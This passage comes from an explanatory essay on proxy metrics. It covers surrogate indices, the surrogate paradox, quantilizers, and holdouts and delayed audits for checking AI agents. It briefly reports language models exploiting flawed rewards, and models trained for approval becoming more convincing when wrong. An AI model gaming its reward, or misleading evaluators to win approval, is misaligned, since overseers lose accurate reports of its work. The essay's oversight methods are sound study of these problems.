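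The method also requires that treatment in the experiment be random, or as good as random after accounting for background characteristics. And the link between early and late outcomes has to be the same in both datasets.

Athey and colleagues tested the index on a California job training program with nine years of results. They set aside the long-term results from Riverside and built the index with data from three other places. Using employment, earnings and welfare data from only the first six quarters, their estimate came close to the program's nine-year effect on employment, with standard errors 35 percent smaller. They propose a library of early outcomes that have worked for particular kinds of program, so that a new training program could use the same six-quarter measures.

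*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) gives some evidence that an index can also work as a target. The study compared ways of choosing which customers to treat. Choosing customers to raise revenue over the first one to six months didn't detectably beat the company's existing practice. Choosing them with an index that predicted 18-month revenue worked better. After the first month, the index's estimates of the average effect were indistinguishable from estimates based on actual 18-month revenue.

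### The surrogate paradox

A treatment can improve an early outcome that usually precedes a good later outcome and still make the later outcome worse. Statisticians call this the *surrogate paradox*. Suppose a company has an app with 1,000 subscribers and is considering daily notifications. In its older records, 80 percent of people who were active on day 7 were still subscribed a year later, compared with 20 percent of those who weren't active that day.

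| | Without notifications | With notifications |
|---|---|---|
| Active on day 7 | 500 | 600 |
| Active people who stay for a year | 80% | 70% |
| Inactive people who stay for a year | 20% | 10% |
| Subscribers after a year, predicted | 500 | 560 |
| Subscribers after a year, actual | 500 | 460 |

The notifications bring 100 more people back on day 7, so the index predicts 60 more subscribers. But the notifications also annoy everyone, and the app ends up with 40 fewer subscribers. In both groups, people who are active on day 7 are still much more likely to stay than inactive people.

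Here the notifications affect subscriptions through something other than activity on day 7, but the paradox can also occur when the entire effect goes through that activity. Suppose notifications bring back 200 casual users, who are no more likely to renew as a result, and drive away 100 regular users, who are 70 percentage points less likely to renew once they lose the habit. Activity rises by 100 people, but the app loses 70 subscribers. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) attributes the paradox to missing data on the late outcome combined with unmeasured factors, such as whether a user is casual or regular.

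*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule out the paradox: people with better early results tend to have better late ones, the treatment doesn't make good early results less common, and treated people do better later than untreated people with the same early result. Both notification examples fail the last condition. The only way to discover that is by following some notification recipients for the full year.

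Participants in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop generally preferred to learn surrogates from past experiments rather than from ordinary records. In ordinary records, people with more free time may use a service more this week and also stay longer, even if this week's use has no effect on whether they stay. But few companies have enough long experiments to learn from, and lessons from old notification experiments may not apply to new ones or to changes in ranking.

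Chance can also make a surrogate look better than it is. If a treatment group happens to contain more enthusiastic users, both its early and late results will look good even if the treatment did nothing. Researchers can avoid this by randomly dividing each experiment's users in half and measuring the early effect in one half and the late effect in the other. Sigerson and colleagues also report that an elaborate index is often little better than the early value of the outcome itself, such as this week's activity when predicting activity in six months. Managers find the early value easier to trust because they can see why it changed.

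### Optimizing less

A company that can't fix its score can give the score less influence. In the multitask model, the best bonus for a measured task shrinks as the work it displaces becomes more valuable, and can reach zero. When the score counts for less, software needs something else to guide its choices. Developers training language models often add a penalty for moving far from the model's earlier behavior. The penalty limits how far the model can exploit a flawed reward, but it also limits improvements people would want.

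A *quantilizer*, which the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, picks at random from the highest-scoring options instead of always taking the best one. It starts with a *base distribution* of options considered reasonably safe, such as plans that experienced employees might suggest. It then keeps the top fraction $q$ by score and chooses among those in proportion to their original probabilities. No option can become more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was, so for any kind of harm $c$ that is never negative,

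$$E_{\text{quantilizer}}[c]\le\frac{1}{q}\,E_{\text{base}}[c]$$

Suppose one plan in 10,000 is a fraud that would produce spectacular sales figures. An optimizer that always picks the highest-scoring plan will choose the fraud whenever it finds it. A quantilizer with $q$ set to 1 percent has at most a 1 percent chance of choosing it. This protection weakens with repetition, since 100 independent choices at that risk have a 63 percent chance of including at least one fraud.

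Choosing at random from the top-scoring options also sacrifices value when the score is fairly reliable. In the earlier example with equal bell curves for value and error, the best-scoring of 10,000 options was worth 2.7 points more than average. A random choice from the top 1 percent would be worth about 1.9 points more than average.

Quantilizers protect against harm that is rare in the base distribution, but false credit in advertising is common. If a third of ordinary advertising plans spend most of their money on ads shown in searches for the company's own name, and those plans get the most credited sales, the top 1 percent will consist almost entirely of them. A quantilizer would then waste the budget much as a maximizer would. This protection also requires a safe base distribution, which is difficult to supply for work people have never done.

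Separating measured work from unmeasured work can also reduce the pressure. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommended grouping tasks into jobs by how easily an employer can measure them, so that a strong bonus for one task doesn't draw a worker away from another. A company could have one AI agent answer routine support questions and score it on speed, while a second agent with no speed target investigates why customers keep having the same problem.

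Dividing tasks between agents works only if the tasks can be separated. If one agent has to make an answer accurate and another has to make the same answer quick and polite, they must coordinate. The tasks can also compete again when the company sets its budget. If the first agent has impressive figures and the second has none, a manager may move money from the second to the first, and the company will neglect the investigations anyway.

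### Revising the score and using judgment

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also considered designers who keep changing the proxy. In their example of a content recommender, the squares of the four attributes can't add up to more than 100. Suppose each attribute starts at 4 and the designers reward only revenue and engagement quality:

| | Revenue and engagement quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Total value |
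|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| After using spare capacity | 5.8 | 4 | 19.7 |
| Later | 6.8 | 2 | 17.6 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 |

If the designers start rewarding diversity and well-being at the second stage, the total can rise to 20, its maximum. They would then have to revise the reward again before revenue and engagement quality fell too far. If they wait until the end, most of the harm will already have happened, and some neglected outcomes can't be restored. They also have to notice that well-being is falling, even though they left it out of the proxy because it was hard to measure.

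In Haus's advertising experiments, standard attribution was ahead one year and Meta's new setting was ahead the next, so revisions may be needed as often as every year. At the companies in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop, decision-makers treat estimates as one input among several and adjust them when they know a new experiment differs from earlier ones. For example, user interviews might suggest that people will tire of a feature, even though an index trained on other features predicts a lasting gain.

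People can also judge qualities that no metric measures, as METR's maintainers did when they decided whether code was fit to merge. Judging everything would be slow, but a random sample can reveal common problems. If 5 percent of an agent's cases have a serious hidden fault and reviewers always recognize it, checking 60 random cases gives them a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If only 0.5 percent have the fault, the chance is 26 percent.

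AI judges could review far more cases, but they may miss the same problems the agent misses. Judgments also become less useful as a check once they are part of the reward. When Wen and colleagues trained models for approval, the models became more convincing when they were wrong, so higher approval no longer meant higher accuracy. A company could reward an agent on one set of judgments and check it against a separate set, made by different people or with more time and evidence.

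### Holdouts and delayed audits for AI agents

Of advertising's practices, the random holdout, in which a randomly chosen group isn't shown the ads, is the easiest for a company using AI agents to copy. According to *Understand your Conversion Lift based on users measurement data*, Google ignores the usual attribution rules in its ad experiments and compares all conversions in both groups. A company with a support agent could likewise count every complaint that ends, including those not credited to the agent in its records.

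Suppose 10,000 customers complain, and the company randomly chooses 1,000 to wait a day before the agent helps them. Of the complaints the agent handles, 80 percent end within that day, compared with 60 percent of the delayed ones. The agent's records show 7,200 solved complaints, but about 5,400 of those would have ended that day without it, so it caused only about 1,800 to end. The company could make the same comparison separately for billing questions and technical faults to see where the agent is useful.

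About 100 customers per group would be enough to detect a 20-point difference, far fewer than most advertising experiments need. Slow outcomes would still be difficult to measure. If the agent's curt answers raised the share of customers who leave within a year from 10 to 11 percent, the company would need about 17,000 customers per group to detect the change with the same confidence, and it would have to keep the groups separate for much longer than a day.

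An agent can affect the holdout group too. If it rewrites a help page that everyone reads, customers in both groups will solve more problems themselves, and the comparison won't show that benefit. The company could instead introduce the agent region by region in random order, though it would then have fewer independent groups to compare.

*Delayed audits* check results again after the optimizer has received its reward. In Haus' *The Meta Report* (2025), Meta's automated campaigns, called Advantage+, had a 9 percent higher return on average than manually managed ones halfway through the experiments. The two were even by the time the ads stopped, and the automated campaigns were 12 percent behind after a follow-up period averaging about nine days. Haus thinks the automated system was too good at finding people who already intended to buy.

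A company could audit its support agent by drawing a random sample of closed complaints and checking two months later, in records the agent can't edit, whether those customers had the same problem again. Sigerson and colleagues' participants valued even a few long experiments because such experiments can show whether a company's early measures predict what it cares about. Two months of support data could similarly show whether complaints closed quickly tend to stay solved.

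An audit alone doesn't show what the agent caused. If 15 percent of customers have the same problem again, that rate might have been higher or lower without the agent. Following the holdout group for the same two months would show how much the one-day delay changed the rate, but not what would have happened to customers who never got the agent's help.

Some decisions don't allow for a holdout group. A hospital can't randomly withhold emergency care to evaluate an agent that assigns ambulances, though it might be able to compare two safe ways of assigning them. A company that asks an agent to plan a merger can't see how the other choice would have turned out. It could ask people who don't know the agent's target to review the plan before anyone signs it, and check several years later whether the predicted savings appeared. Even if the company then found that the merger had gone badly, it couldn't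 tell how much of the loss the agent had caused.
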